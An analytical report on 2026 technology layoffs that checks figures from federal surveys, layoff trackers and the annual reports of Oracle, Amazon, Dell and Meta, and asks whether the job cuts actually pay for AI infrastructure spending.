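Federal surveys pick up small layoffs, including unannounced ones, because they collect data directly from a sample of employers. For the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks roughly 21,000 workplaces each month how many people they hired, how many quit and how many they laid off or discharged. The last category is broader than layoffs as this report uses the term, since it includes people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose jobs have ended. In 2025 it came to roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, a little over 1% of all jobs.

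Claims for unemployment benefits are more up to date because the government publishes them weekly. In the week to 26 September 2026, 197,000 people made a new claim, close to the lowest number since 1969, 李丹 reported. About 1.7 million were continuing to claim, the fewest since April 2023. Economists expected the September unemployment rate to stay at 4.1%. These figures don't capture every job loss, because some people never claim and severance can delay a claim. Still, a national wave of layoffs would be hard to reconcile with them.

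Finding work was not easy even though layoffs were low. In September, employers announced plans to hire 90,787 people, the fewest for that month since 2011. International Business Times' *U.S. Layoffs Are Near A 57-Year Low* (2026) described employers keeping their workers while job seekers faced long periods of unemployment. The shortage of hiring may matter more than the layoff total to someone who has just lost a job at Oracle or Meta.

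The BLS also publishes payroll data, which show the net change in jobs by industry. In August 2026 the information sector lost 23,000 jobs, compared with an average loss of 8,000 a month over the previous year, while the economy as a whole gained 162,000, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). In September the sector lost another 10,000. That left it with 2.74 million jobs, 120,000 fewer than a year earlier and the fewest since 2015, according to Kumar's *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015* (2026).

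Kumar calls these "information technology" jobs, but the numbers match the information sector, which includes software publishers, data processing and web hosting, along with newspapers, book publishers, broadcasters, film studios and telephone companies. Some of August's 23,000 lost jobs were in publishing and broadcasting. The sector also leaves out much of what most people would call tech, because the BLS puts firms that build and run computer systems for clients under professional services, and makers of chips and computers under manufacturing. The BLS classifies each workplace by what people do there, so an Amazon warehouse and an Amazon data centre fall into different industries.

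A net job loss, like a fall in a single company's headcount, doesn't measure layoffs. The sector would also have shrunk by 23,000 if it had laid off nobody and hired 23,000 fewer people than left.

Human Resources Director presents the August loss as part of the same trend as Challenger's figures. But in August the information sector lost nearly three times as many jobs as usual, while Challenger recorded the fewest announced technology cuts of the year up to then. Timing could explain some of the difference. People who receive 60 days' notice usually stay on the payroll until it runs out, so many of the jobs companies cut in May would have disappeared from the data in July or August. The different industry boundaries and a lack of hiring could explain the rest, but the published totals do not show how much each contributed.

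The article also notes that average hourly pay in the information sector rose 5.2% over the year, against 3.1% across the economy, and suggests that companies were keeping fewer but more senior people. That is plausible, but the average would also rise if the sector lost many of its lower-paid publishing jobs, even if no software company changed its staff.

### A year of tech cuts beside one month of all layoffs

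Unlike the trackers, JOLTS gives a sense of scale. Technology employers announced 154,445 cuts in 2025, while employers of every kind laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people in a typical month that year. The full year of announced technology cuts therefore equaled about 9% of one month's layoffs and discharges. The eleven-month total for 2026 would be about 10% of the same monthly figure.

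The technology figure includes vacancies, buyouts and jobs abroad, which JOLTS leaves out, while the JOLTS figure includes people fired for misconduct. Challenger's count also misses small technology layoffs. These differences are too small to change the result, because even if the actual number of technology layoffs were twice as high, a year of them would be less than a fifth of one month's JOLTS total.

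The national unemployment rate is a poor guide to layoffs in the technology industry because the American labour force is so large, at about 170 million people. If all 178,450 cuts of 2026 had fallen on workers in the United States, and none of those workers had found another job, the rate would have risen by about a tenth of a percentage point, which ordinary monthly variation could hide.

The effect on a single occupation could be much larger. If 20,000 of the people laid off belonged to an occupation with 500,000 members and all stayed out of work, the unemployment rate in that occupation would rise by four percentage points, while the national rate would rise by about one hundredth of a point. Challenger's industry totals would not show the occupational increase either, because they do not record workers' occupations.

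Announced job cuts rose at Bay Area technology companies but fell across California as a whole. The Bay Area companies had announced about 13,900 cuts by 18 September 2026, compared with nearly 10,170 in all of 2025, 商傳媒 reports. Meta alone accounted for 3,715 of them. Employers across California announced 21% fewer cuts through November than a year earlier. Overall job growth in the Bay Area can also hide technology losses. In August, the region gained 7,800 jobs overall while its technology industry lost 2,900.

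## Company filings: Oracle, Amazon and Dell

Layoffs at a few large companies pushed the Layoffs.fyi count past its 2025 total. Free Press Journal reported that on 2 September the count included close to 21,000 layoffs at Oracle, 17,267 at Amazon and 11,000 at Dell. Together these made up about 40% of the 123,305 layoffs on the list, which exceeded the 2025 total by only 699.

Readers can check these entries against company documents. Companies whose shares trade in the United States file an annual report, usually a Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Oracle and Dell reported their headcount and restructuring costs in theirs, but neither said how much of the fall in headcount came from layoffs and how much from attrition. For Amazon, the best evidence is what a senior executive wrote to staff.

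### Oracle's headcount in two annual reports

Oracle, a Texas company that sells databases, business software and cloud computing, ends its financial year on 31 May. Oracle (2025) reported about 162,000 full-time employees at the end of May 2025. A year later, Oracle (2026) reported about 141,000, a fall of 13%. The changes in the table are the differences between the two reports' figures. Because Oracle rounds to the nearest thousand, the percentages for small groups are very rough.

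| Group | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
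| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33% |
| All employees | 162,000 | 141,000 | −21,000 | −13% |

Oracle's research and development lost more people than sales and marketing, though sales and marketing lost a larger share of its staff. The Week's *Oracle's fresh layoffs could hit 3000 Indians* (2026) instead named sales and marketing as the area with the most job cuts.

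Layoffs, attrition and new hiring all affect headcount, as in the Norbury Systems example, so Oracle's fall of 21,000 is not a count of layoffs. The headline of Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) mistakenly treats it as one.

In its 2026 annual report, Oracle listed management changes, product changes, poor performance and new strategies as reasons for its cuts, and said that adopting AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". It attributed most of the restructuring plan to its emphasis on cloud products. In a press release that March, Oracle (2026) wrote that AI coding tools let it build more software "in less time with fewer people". The loss of 7,000 people in research and development fits that explanation, but code generation less obviously explains why sales and marketing shrank by almost a fifth.

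### When Oracle made the cuts

Some of Oracle's cuts in that financial year came in calendar 2025. That August, it cut about 10% of its staff in India, mostly in its cloud infrastructure division, along with employees in the United States, Israel and Canada, according to People Matters' *Oracle lays off 10% of India staff in cloud and AI restructuring* (2025). On 5 September, Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that records large restructurings, listed more than 3,000 planned job losses at Oracle worldwide, including 404 in Romania, and expected them to take effect between November and early January.

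Stocktwits' *Oracle Quietly Raises Restructuring Fund By $500M* (2026) also put the August and September layoffs at over 3,000. That total is probably low, because if Oracle had about 30,000 employees in India, as most reports assume, a 10% cut there would account for 3,000 people and leave almost none of the layoffs for the other countries.

A much larger round followed at the end of March 2026. Employees in the United States, India, Canada and Mexico received termination emails before the working day was under way, according to The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026). Outlook Business' *Oracle Fires 12,000 in India, More Cuts Expected Within a Month* (2026) reported that Oracle's email to staff in India cited "certain organisational changes".

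Yet more than half of the year's restructuring cost came before that round. Stocktwits reported that Oracle had spent $982 million by its filing in early March. Oracle recorded $1,779 million for the full year, compared with $299 million the year before. If the earlier cuts had covered only 3,000 people, they would have cost about $327,000 per person, far more than ordinary severance.

Oracle may have laid off many more people in small groups over the autumn and winter. It may also have recorded some of the March round's cost in advance, which accounting rules allow when a company expects to pay severance and can estimate how much. About half of the cost up to March fell outside Oracle's three operating segments, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*. Research and development also falls outside those segments, so Oracle was probably cutting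 developers, or preparing to, well before the emails went out.

Lee probably took his Layoffs.fyi entry of close to 21,000 from the annual report, since it closely matches the fall in headcount. That fall covers June 2025 to May 2026, so unless he adjusted the figure, his 2026 list includes at least 3,000 people who lost their jobs in 2025. He may also have counted some of them in the 2025 total.

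### Where 30,000 and 25,254 came from

The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that Oracle's spring cuts would affect 20,000 to 30,000 people, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Cuts 30,000 Jobs Globally in Sudden AI Pivot* (2026). The figure of 30,000 began as the top of that range. Indian outlets reported 30,000 cuts worldwide and 12,000 in India. Outlook Business traced the Indian figure to affected employees who had spoken to the news agency Press Trust of India.

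*Oracle Corporation Fires Up To 30,000 Employees; India Layoffs Estimated At 12,000* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quoted a former employee who had lost his job the previous September and was repeating what friends and human resources staff had told him. By late April, NerdWallet listed 30,000 layoffs at Oracle with no range or qualification.

Oracle's annual report makes it unlikely that the company laid off 30,000 people in the spring. Its headcount fell by only 21,000 over the year. If it had laid off 30,000 people in the spring and 3,000 the previous autumn, it would have had to hire 12,000 more people than resigned. Notice periods could explain part of the gap, because some laid-off employees might still have been on the payroll on 31 May. There were probably few of them in the United States, where 60 days' notice given at the end of March would have run out at the end of May.

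TradingPlatforms' figure of 25,254 is harder to explain. IANS's *Global Tech Layoffs Hit 1.63 Lakh in 2026* (2026) described it as the total for several rounds since January but gave no breakdown. SkillSyncer's 30,254 is exactly 5,000 higher, so the two compilers seem to have added the same 254 people to different round numbers.

Those 254 people may come from notices that Oracle filed in California in late summer 2025. According to Outlook Business' *Oracle Lays Off 100 Staff in India amid AI-led Global Job Cuts*, the notices covered 187 workers in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara, a total of 254. TradingPlatforms could have added them to 25,000, the midpoint of TD Cowen's range, and SkillSyncer to 30,000, the top of it. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the 25,254 figure combines an analyst's rough estimate with notices from 2025 rather than 2026.

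Lee may also have started with 30,000 and lowered the entry after Oracle filed its annual report in June. That would help explain why his count rose by only about 9,000 in June and July, when Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded about 25,000 technology job cuts by US-based employers. But the two counts differ in many other ways, so this is only a possibility.

### Oracle's cuts in India

Estimates for India varied even more than the worldwide ones. Affected employees reported 12,000 job cuts there in the spring, but *What Oracle Layoffs Signal For Techies* (Rediff, 2026) cites company sources who put the number at about 2,500 to 3,000. Rediff also put Oracle's total workforce in India at 50,000, while Outlook Business put it at about 30,000.

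In August, People Matters' *India may have absorbed over half of Oracle’s 21,000 job cuts* (2026) cited estimates that would put India's losses above 10,500. That would be nearly all of the 12,000 drop in Oracle's headcount outside the United States over the whole year. Oracle also cut jobs in Canada, Mexico, Romania and Israel, so the estimates can be right only if it hired enough people elsewhere to offset most of those cuts.

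A later headcount also supports the lower estimate. Free Press Journal's *Oracle India Cuts Jobs Again; Back-Office & Product Engineering Roles Worst Hit* (2026) reported that Oracle had about 27,000 employees in India after several rounds of cuts since April. If Oracle had started with 30,000 and laid off 12,000, only 18,000 would have remained. If it had started with Rediff's figure of 50,000, it would have lost 23,000, almost twice its entire decline outside the United States.

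Another round of Oracle layoffs reached India in mid-September 2026, after managers had drawn up lists of people to lay off. On 1 September, before the layoff emails went out, The Week reported an industry estimate of 3,000 job cuts in India. On 15 September, The New Indian Express reported 2,000 to 2,500 in *Oracle India layoffs may affect up to 2,500 employees* (2026), based on accounts from current and former employees, though some claimed 3,000 to 4,000.

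In India, Oracle cut the most jobs in product engineering and fewer in support and consulting, according to The Pioneer's *Oracle begins a fresh round of layoffs in India* (2026). Estimates of the worldwide total ranged from just over 3,000 so far to between 7,000 and 10,000. Oracle did not comment. The Pioneer also cited a report that Oracle had withdrawn job offers to Indian graduates, which limits future headcount but does not count as layoffs.

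Oracle's restructuring costs point towards the higher worldwide estimate. On 11 September, Oracle raised the expected cost of its restructuring plan by about $700 million, to roughly $2.8 billion. In the year to May, its restructuring costs divided by the fall in its headcount came to about $85,000 per job. At that rate, $700 million would cover about 8,300 job cuts. This check is rough because the money also covers ending contracts, and severance varies greatly between countries.

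The Pioneer reported that employee trackers now put Oracle's cumulative total close to 30,000. Adding 7,000 to 10,000 to the earlier 21,000 gives about that number. That total covers more than fifteen months, so it does not confirm the April reports that Oracle had cut 30,000 jobs at once.

### Amazon: 14,000 in October and 16,000 in January

Amazon announced the second of its two rounds of layoffs, about 16,000 roles, on 28 January 2026, according to ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026). This round and the 14,000 corporate layoffs of October 2025 together made up about 10% of Amazon's corporate workforce, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs as AI Drives Shift* (2026), so the January round alone was about 5%. It affected the cloud business, Alexa, Prime Video, devices and advertising, among other teams,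 according to Mullick's *Major layoffs of 2026* (2026).

Amazon described both rounds as parts of one reorganisation to reduce layers of management and remove bureaucracy. Beth Galetti, its senior vice president for people experience and technology, wrote in January that many teams had finalised their changes in October but others "did not complete that work until now", as quoted in Retail Customer Experience's *Amazon slicing 16K jobs in re-organizational strategy* (2026). She added that Amazon did not plan to announce broad cuts every few months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026).

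Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that AI would reduce the corporate workforce. Amazon attributed the first round of cuts partly to changes that AI was bringing to business, according to Good Morning America (2026). McGraw Hill's *Amazon Layoffs* (2026) therefore goes too far, for that round, in maintaining that Amazon's leaders did not discuss AI's effect when they made the cuts. The aims Galetti gave in January concerned Amazon's structure.

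The 16,000 figure refers to affected roles, so fewer people may have left. Amazon gave US employees 90 days to look for another job within the company and offered severance to those who did not find or want one, according to AP's *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026). Amazon's total headcount would be a poor way to check how many left, because its holiday recruitment of 250,000 people is much larger than the corporate cuts.

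Layoffs.fyi's figure of 17,267 is 1,267 higher than the number Amazon announced in January. Mullick lists two later cuts that might explain part of the difference. In February, Amazon notified Washington state that it would eliminate 2,200 positions, including 401 linked to facility closures. In March, it cut at least 100 white-collar jobs in its robotics division.

Mullick counts the 2,200 as a further round, but most of them were probably among the 16,000 that Amazon had announced days earlier. If Lee had added all 2,200, his figure for Amazon would be at least 18,200. Adding only the 401 jobs at closing facilities and the 100 in robotics to the 16,000 gives 16,501, which is 766 short of his figure. The remaining 766 may come from smaller cuts elsewhere, but they are not itemised in the published total.

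### Dell: a fall in headcount over a year

Dell had about 108,000 employees on 31 January 2025, according to Reuters' *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025* (2025), and about 97,000 on 30 January 2026, according to Dell Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026). The difference is the 11,000 that Layoffs.fyi lists. The 10-K, filed on 16 March, disclosed how much Dell's workforce had shrunk over the previous year. News sites then reported the decrease as a job cut, but Dell did not announce 11,000 layoffs that day.

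Dell attributed the fall to "employee reorganizations, limitation of external hiring, and other actions". The limits on hiring suggest that some of the fall came from attrition, but, as Fox 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* (2026) pointed out, Dell did not report how much came from layoffs and how much from unfilled posts.

Some of the fall may have come from Dell's sale of its cybersecurity company Secureworks on 3 February 2025, three days after the date of the earlier headcount. If the 108,000 included Secureworks employees, they dropped out of Dell's headcount without losing their jobs.

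Dell's severance costs show that it laid off a substantial number of people. It recorded $569 million for the year, according to Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* (2026). If layoffs accounted for the entire 11,000 fall in headcount, the average severance would be about $52,000 per person. If they accounted for only half, it would be about $103,000, which is high but not impossible for a workforce with many senior staff. Attrition is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall, but the exact number of layoffs can't be calculated from these costs.

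The fall also continued an older trend. Dell had 133,000 employees in early 2023, and its headcount fell by 13,000, 12,000 and 11,000 in successive years. CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent* (2026) puts the total decline at 27%. The latest drop, the one that reached the 2026 lists, was the smallest of the three. Severance was also higher in the two earlier years, at $648 million and $693 million.

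Dell's financial year ran from 1 February 2025 to 30 January 2026, so 334 of its 364 days fell in calendar 2025. If headcount fell at an even pace, about 10,100 of the 11,000 had left by the end of December and about 900 left in January. The cuts may have been uneven, but the entry would belong in 2026 only if nearly all of them came in January.

### How these entries affect the comparison with 2025

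The table starts from the Layoffs.fyi count of 2 September and changes one or two entries at a time. It uses 21,000 for Oracle's original entry and compares each result with the 2025 total of 122,606.

| Change to the 2026 count | 2026 total | Difference from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 123,305 | +699 |
| Oracle at 30,000 | 132,305 | +9,699 |
| Oracle at 25,254 | 127,559 | +4,953 |
| Amazon at 16,000 | 122,038 | −568 |
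| Oracle without 3,000 layoffs from 2025 | 120,305 | −2,301 |
| Dell at 900, its estimated share for January 2026 | 113,205 | −9,401 |
| Dell removed | 112,305 | −10,301 |
| Dell removed and Oracle at 30,000 | 121,305 | −1,301 |

The 2026 count's lead over the 2025 total was so small that using Amazon's own announced figure would have erased it. That change is debatable, because Amazon did cut some jobs after January. The case for changing Dell's entry is much stronger, since most of the fall in its headcount happened in 2025 and an unknown part of it was attrition. Without Dell, the 2026 count would have been below the 2025 total even with the highest published figure for Oracle.

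A fair test would apply the same rule to the 2025 list. In March 2025 Dell reported that its headcount had dropped by 12,000 over the previous financial year, which was mostly in 2024. If Lee entered those 12,000 under 2025, removing both Dell entries would leave 110,606 for 2025 and 112,305 for 2026, so 2026 would still be ahead. The published totals don't show whether he did, and other companies' entries may raise the same problem.

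The 2 September count put 2026 ahead of 2025 only because it treated a year's fall in Dell's headcount as layoffs in 2026. Correcting that would probably have only delayed the milestone. The 2026 count would have needed another 10,302 layoffs to pass the 2025 total, and Oracle's September round alone may have supplied most of them. TrueUp added roughly 21,000 layoffs between the start of September and 23 October, and half that number would have been enough on Layoffs.fyi.

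## Company accounts: whether the cuts pay for AI spending

Many of the companies that cut jobs in 2026 were also spending record sums on data centres and chips. Executives and journalists have often linked the two, saying that companies lay people off to free money for AI. Company accounts offer a way to test this claim, because they show what a company spends and where it gets the cash. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the best case to examine because its chief executive made the link himself.

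Mark Zuckerberg told employees on 30 April that Meta had "two major cost centres", computing infrastructure and people. Spending more on one left less for the other, he said, so "we do need to take down the size of the company somewhat". The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026) treated these remarks as the clearest statement of a trade-off that other companies were also making. It wrote that Oracle had cut up to 30,000 people to fund a $156 billion commitment to AI infrastructure. A TechSpot headline described the whole industry as cutting jobs "to fund AI".

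AI spending may have led companies to lay off workers even if the savings cover little of that spending. Similarly, a family with a large new mortgage may cancel its newspaper subscription because of the mortgage, even though the savings would cover almost none of it.

### Meta's layoffs in May 2026

The plan behind the layoffs dates from January, when Zuckerberg and his senior executives met at his compound in Hawaii. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), by Katie Paul of Reuters, reconstructs the plan from internal documents and interviews. Under Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, through layoffs and transfers, in two waves in May and November. One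 human resources executive expected the cuts to be at least as large as those three years earlier, when Meta shed about 25% of its staff.

Reuters first reported in March that Meta might lay off 20% or more of its staff. Its sources said the cuts were meant to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and prepare for AI agents to do more of the work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026). Meta called the report "speculative".

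On 23 April, Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, confirmed a smaller cut in a memo to staff. Meta would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, on 20 May and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. Gale said the aims were to make the company more efficient and to "offset the other investments we're making" (quoted in OPB, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026). The memo did not name those investments, but Fortune (2026) took the phrase to mean AI spending, and Zuckerberg confirmed this a week later.

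He also told employees that their use of AI tools was not driving the layoffs. According to FOX 29's *Meta CEO warns more layoffs possible, blames capital spending for AI* (2026), he said the cuts were unrelated to the reorganisation of teams around AI agents. That is hard to reconcile with Project OT, which put the layoffs and the reorganisation in one plan. Meta later confirmed the project to Reuters and said it was meant to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work. It said the 60% figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams. Capital expenditure was therefore probably a real reason for the layoffs, but Meta's leaders had also expected to need fewer people.

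On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. Reuters could not establish why. Meta went ahead with the first wave the next day. That same week, it moved about 7,000 other employees into AI work, many of them into four new units (SiliconANGLE, *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units*, 2026). Some engineers now wrote software puzzles for training AI models. According to Orosz (2026) in *The Pulse*, a newsletter issue for software engineers, infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to such work.

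*‘We’ve made mistakes’* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the layoffs and transfers together affected nearly 20% of Meta's workforce. The article covers a June memo in which Zuckerberg acknowledged errors. He had already told the remaining staff that he expected no other company-wide layoffs in 2026.

In July, Zuckerberg conceded that Meta's AI agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected, though he still predicted benefits within three to six months. Changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users rose only 36%, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026). Major technical and security incidents rose 40%.

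Meta (2026) reported 78,865 employees at the end of 2025. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported 75,472 at the end of June, but that number still included the roughly 8,000 people it had laid off in May. The drop of about 3,400 therefore had other causes.

Layoffs.fyi lists 10,400 layoffs at Meta in 2026, about 2,400 more than in the May round. Earlier cuts probably explain some of the difference. Fortune reported in April that Meta had already cut jobs that year in Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, and in other teams.

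### Meta's spending and where the cash came from

As of October, Meta planned capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, about twice its 2025 total. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, also reported that free cash flow had turned negative in the third quarter. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capital expenditure. In the table, the third-quarter figures come from Gerut and the others from Meta's results. Capital expenditure for 2025 and third-quarter cash from operations are calculated from the other two columns.

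| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $115.8bn | $72.2bn | $43.6bn |
| January to March 2026 | $32.2bn | $19.8bn | $12.4bn |
| April to June 2026 | $31.9bn | $31.1bn | $0.8bn |
| July to September 2026 | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |

Meta's operations brought in almost the same amount of cash each quarter, while its capital expenditure rose by about 75% between the first quarter and the third. Meta would have to spend another $49 billion in the last three months of the year to reach even the lower end of its plan. If its operations brought in about $33 billion again, free cash flow for 2026 would be between −$5 billion and −$15 billion.

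Meta had other sources of money. It spent $22.9 billion on share buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. That freed more than the $20.2 billion rise in its capital expenditure between the two periods. Meta also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, which raised its long-term debt to $83.7 billion. By October it was planning a new class of non-voting shares to raise more, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

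Meta also had plenty of cash when it made the layoffs. It held $81.2 billion in cash and securities at the end of March (Meta, 2026) and $90.3 billion at the end of June.

### What the layoffs save

Meta has not published how much it saves from layoffs, so any estimate depends on an assumed cost per employee. The table uses $400,000 a year, including pay, shares and benefits, and compares the estimated savings with $145 billion, the top of Meta's spending plan.

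| Jobs | Number | Saving per year | Share of $145bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| May layoffs | 8,000 | $3.2bn | 2.2% |
| Layoffs.fyi's entry for Meta | 10,400 | $4.2bn | 2.9% |
| May layoffs and unfilled roles | 14,000 | $5.6bn | 3.9% |
| Every employee at the end of 2025 | 78,865 | $31.5bn | 21.8% |

Based on Layoffs.fyi's figure, a full year of savings from Meta's job cuts would pay for about ten and a half days of its capital expenditure. Dismissing its entire workforce would have covered less than a quarter of its capital expenditure budget. Even at an assumed cost of $800,000 per employee, cutting the 10,400 jobs would cover less than 6% of that budget.

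Meta's accounts suggest that $400,000 may be low for the average employee. In the first half of 2026 the company recorded $13.7 billion of share-based pay, equivalent to about $355,000 per employee a year before salary. But a few very large packages for AI researchers could raise that average well above what most laid-off employees had earned. Granting shares also uses little cash. If half of the assumed $400,000 consisted of shares, the cash saving from 10,400 jobs would be closer to $2.1 billion.

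The saving in 2026 was smaller still. Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance for the May layoffs, or about $147,500 per person. Employees in the United States received 16 weeks' base pay plus two weeks for each year of service, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Even if Meta had stopped all other pay to the 8,000 people on 20 May, it would have saved about $2 billion by the end of December. Subtracting severance leaves $0.8 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of the year's capital expenditure.

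Oracle's headcount fell by 21,000, with more than half of the drop outside the United States, so the same calculation needs a lower cost per employee. At an assumed $150,000 each, the reduction would save about $3.2 billion a year, or 2% of the $156 billion that The Next Web gives for Oracle's AI commitment. Oracle will presumably spend that sum over several years, so a multi-year comparison is fairer. Five years of savings would total almost $16 billion, about 10% of the commitment. Oracle's restructuring costs of $1.8 billion for the year would offset about the first seven months of savings.

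Layoffs also pay for little of the spending across the industry. Melissa Otto, head of research at the data service Visible Alpha, expected technology companies' capital expenditure on infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, Gerut reported. If each of the 123,305 layoffs on Layoffs.fyi's list of 2 September saved $200,000 a year, the total saving would be about $25 billion. That is 3% of the $790 billion and 6% of the increase from 2025, although many companies on the list were not building data centres.

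### Savings that recur, and a comparison with profit

A job cut made in 2026 saves money every year, but the savings remain a few per cent of capital spending as long as companies keep building new data centres. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Meta planned to spend $600 billion on data centres by 2028, and Otto expected the whole industry's capital expenditure to rise again in 2027, to $1.2 trillion.

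Recurring savings are more useful for paying interest. At an assumed rate of 5%, $4.2 billion a year would cover the interest on about $83 billion, roughly Meta's entire long-term debt at the end of June. It would not repay the debt itself, and the cash part of the savings might cover only half the interest. But a company that borrows to build data centres can use lower wage costs to help pay the interest, so the layoffs matter more than their share of the budget suggests.

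Meta's savings also look larger when compared with its free cash flow, the cash left after the spending. Free cash flow was about $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026, down from $29.5 billion in the same months of 2025. A full year's saving of $4.2 billion is more than a third of the 2026 figure. It would also cover between a quarter and four fifths of the shortfall that Meta's spending plan implies for 2026, though most of the saving won't come until 2027.

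The effect on profit is similar. Capital expenditure reduces profit gradually, because a company spreads the cost of a building or a chip over the years it expects to use it. Meta's charge for this, called depreciation, was $4.1 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate, depreciation would rise by about $8 billion over a full year, and savings of $4.2 billion would offset about half of that.

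Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, fell from 40% to 20% in the third quarter. Most of the fall came from a legal settlement, without which the margin would have been about 35%. The assumed savings equal about 1.6% of Meta's expected 2026 revenue, so they could offset about a third of the remaining five-point fall.

Yet Meta did not cut its overall spending on people to match. Although it was employing fewer people, its share-based pay rose by $4.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That increase is more than Meta would save in a whole year by cutting 10,400 jobs. Research and development costs also rose by two thirds in the second quarter, although these include computing as well as pay. Zuckerberg's description of the budget as split between computers and people therefore leaves out a large shift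 of money among employees.

Layoffs might also help a company indirectly, by convincing investors and lenders that it can control its costs. Meta's share price shows little sign of this. Six days after Gale's memo, Meta raised both ends of its planned range for capital expenditure by $10 billion, and its shares fell 9% in after-hours trading, though they might have fallen further without the announced layoffs. In October the shares rose more than 5% after hours despite the negative free cash flow. Gerut attributed the rise to revenue growth and interest in Meta's new AI tools.

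The increase in April was also more than twice what cutting 10,400 jobs would save in a year. If Meta had needed the layoffs to pay for its data centres, it could hardly have added $10 billion to the plan within a week of announcing the cuts. The accounts fit a more modest claim, that rising AI costs gave Meta a reason to save on staff and that the savings protected part of its profit and free cash flow. Most of the money for the data centres came from Meta's advertising business, and much of the rest came from new borrowing and the end of share buybacks.

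## Company cases from early August: Zillow, Etsy, TikTok and Google

Zillow, Etsy, TikTok and Google cut about 1,020 jobs between them in layoffs reported in the first week of August, roughly an eighth as many as Meta cut in May. None of the four gave AI as the reason, but reporters raised it in their coverage of each company. The estimated share of Google's staff in the table assumes a workforce of about 200,000, the size implied by Alphabet's January 2023 layoffs.

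| Company | Made public | Jobs | Share of staff | Work affected | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | 4 August | just over 500 | about 7% | not disclosed | cost discipline and efficiency |
| Etsy | 5 August | about 220 | 12% | mostly product and engineering | better coordination, faster decisions |
| TikTok | 5 August | 250 | not given | includes some content moderation | bringing teams closer together |
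| Google | 5 August | 52 | about 0.03% | mostly software engineering | none |

### Zillow

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. Its chief executive, Jeremy Wacksman, announced the layoffs in a blog post, writing that further growth "requires us to work differently than we do today" and that Zillow needed "a disciplined cost structure", as quoted in Real Estate News' *Zillow cuts 500+ roles ahead of Q2 earnings release* (2026). The company did not say which teams lost people, according to Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Cuts 500 Jobs Ahead of Second Quarter Earnings* (2026).

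Reporters made the connection with AI, as in KIRO 7's headline *Zillow slashes 500+ jobs as company leans harder into AI* (2026). They had some basis for it, since Wacksman had told investors in May that Zillow was "rapidly becoming an AI-native company". But a couple of weeks earlier he had described the gains from retraining employees to use AI as "small, but they're compounding". Small gains in spring are weak evidence that AI could replace 500 people by August. Zillow did not immediately answer when Real Estate News asked whether AI had played a role.

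GeekWire reported that senior staff held most of the 91 jobs in Zillow's Washington state notice. Senior staff are paid more, so cutting their jobs fits Wacksman's stated aim of controlling costs. But those 91 jobs are less than a fifth of the total, and senior staff may be more common in Washington, where Zillow has its headquarters.

The day after the announcement, Zillow (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $772 million, up 18% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $4 million. The quarter included $36 million of restructuring costs, without which Zillow would have made a profit of about $32 million before any change in tax. Zillow did not itemise those costs, but they may include severance for the 500 people it laid off five weeks after the quarter ended, so the loss is poor evidence that Zillow had to cut jobs. If the costs were all severance for those layoffs, they come to about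 $72,000 per person, which is plausible, and Zillow had probably decided on the layoffs by the end of June.

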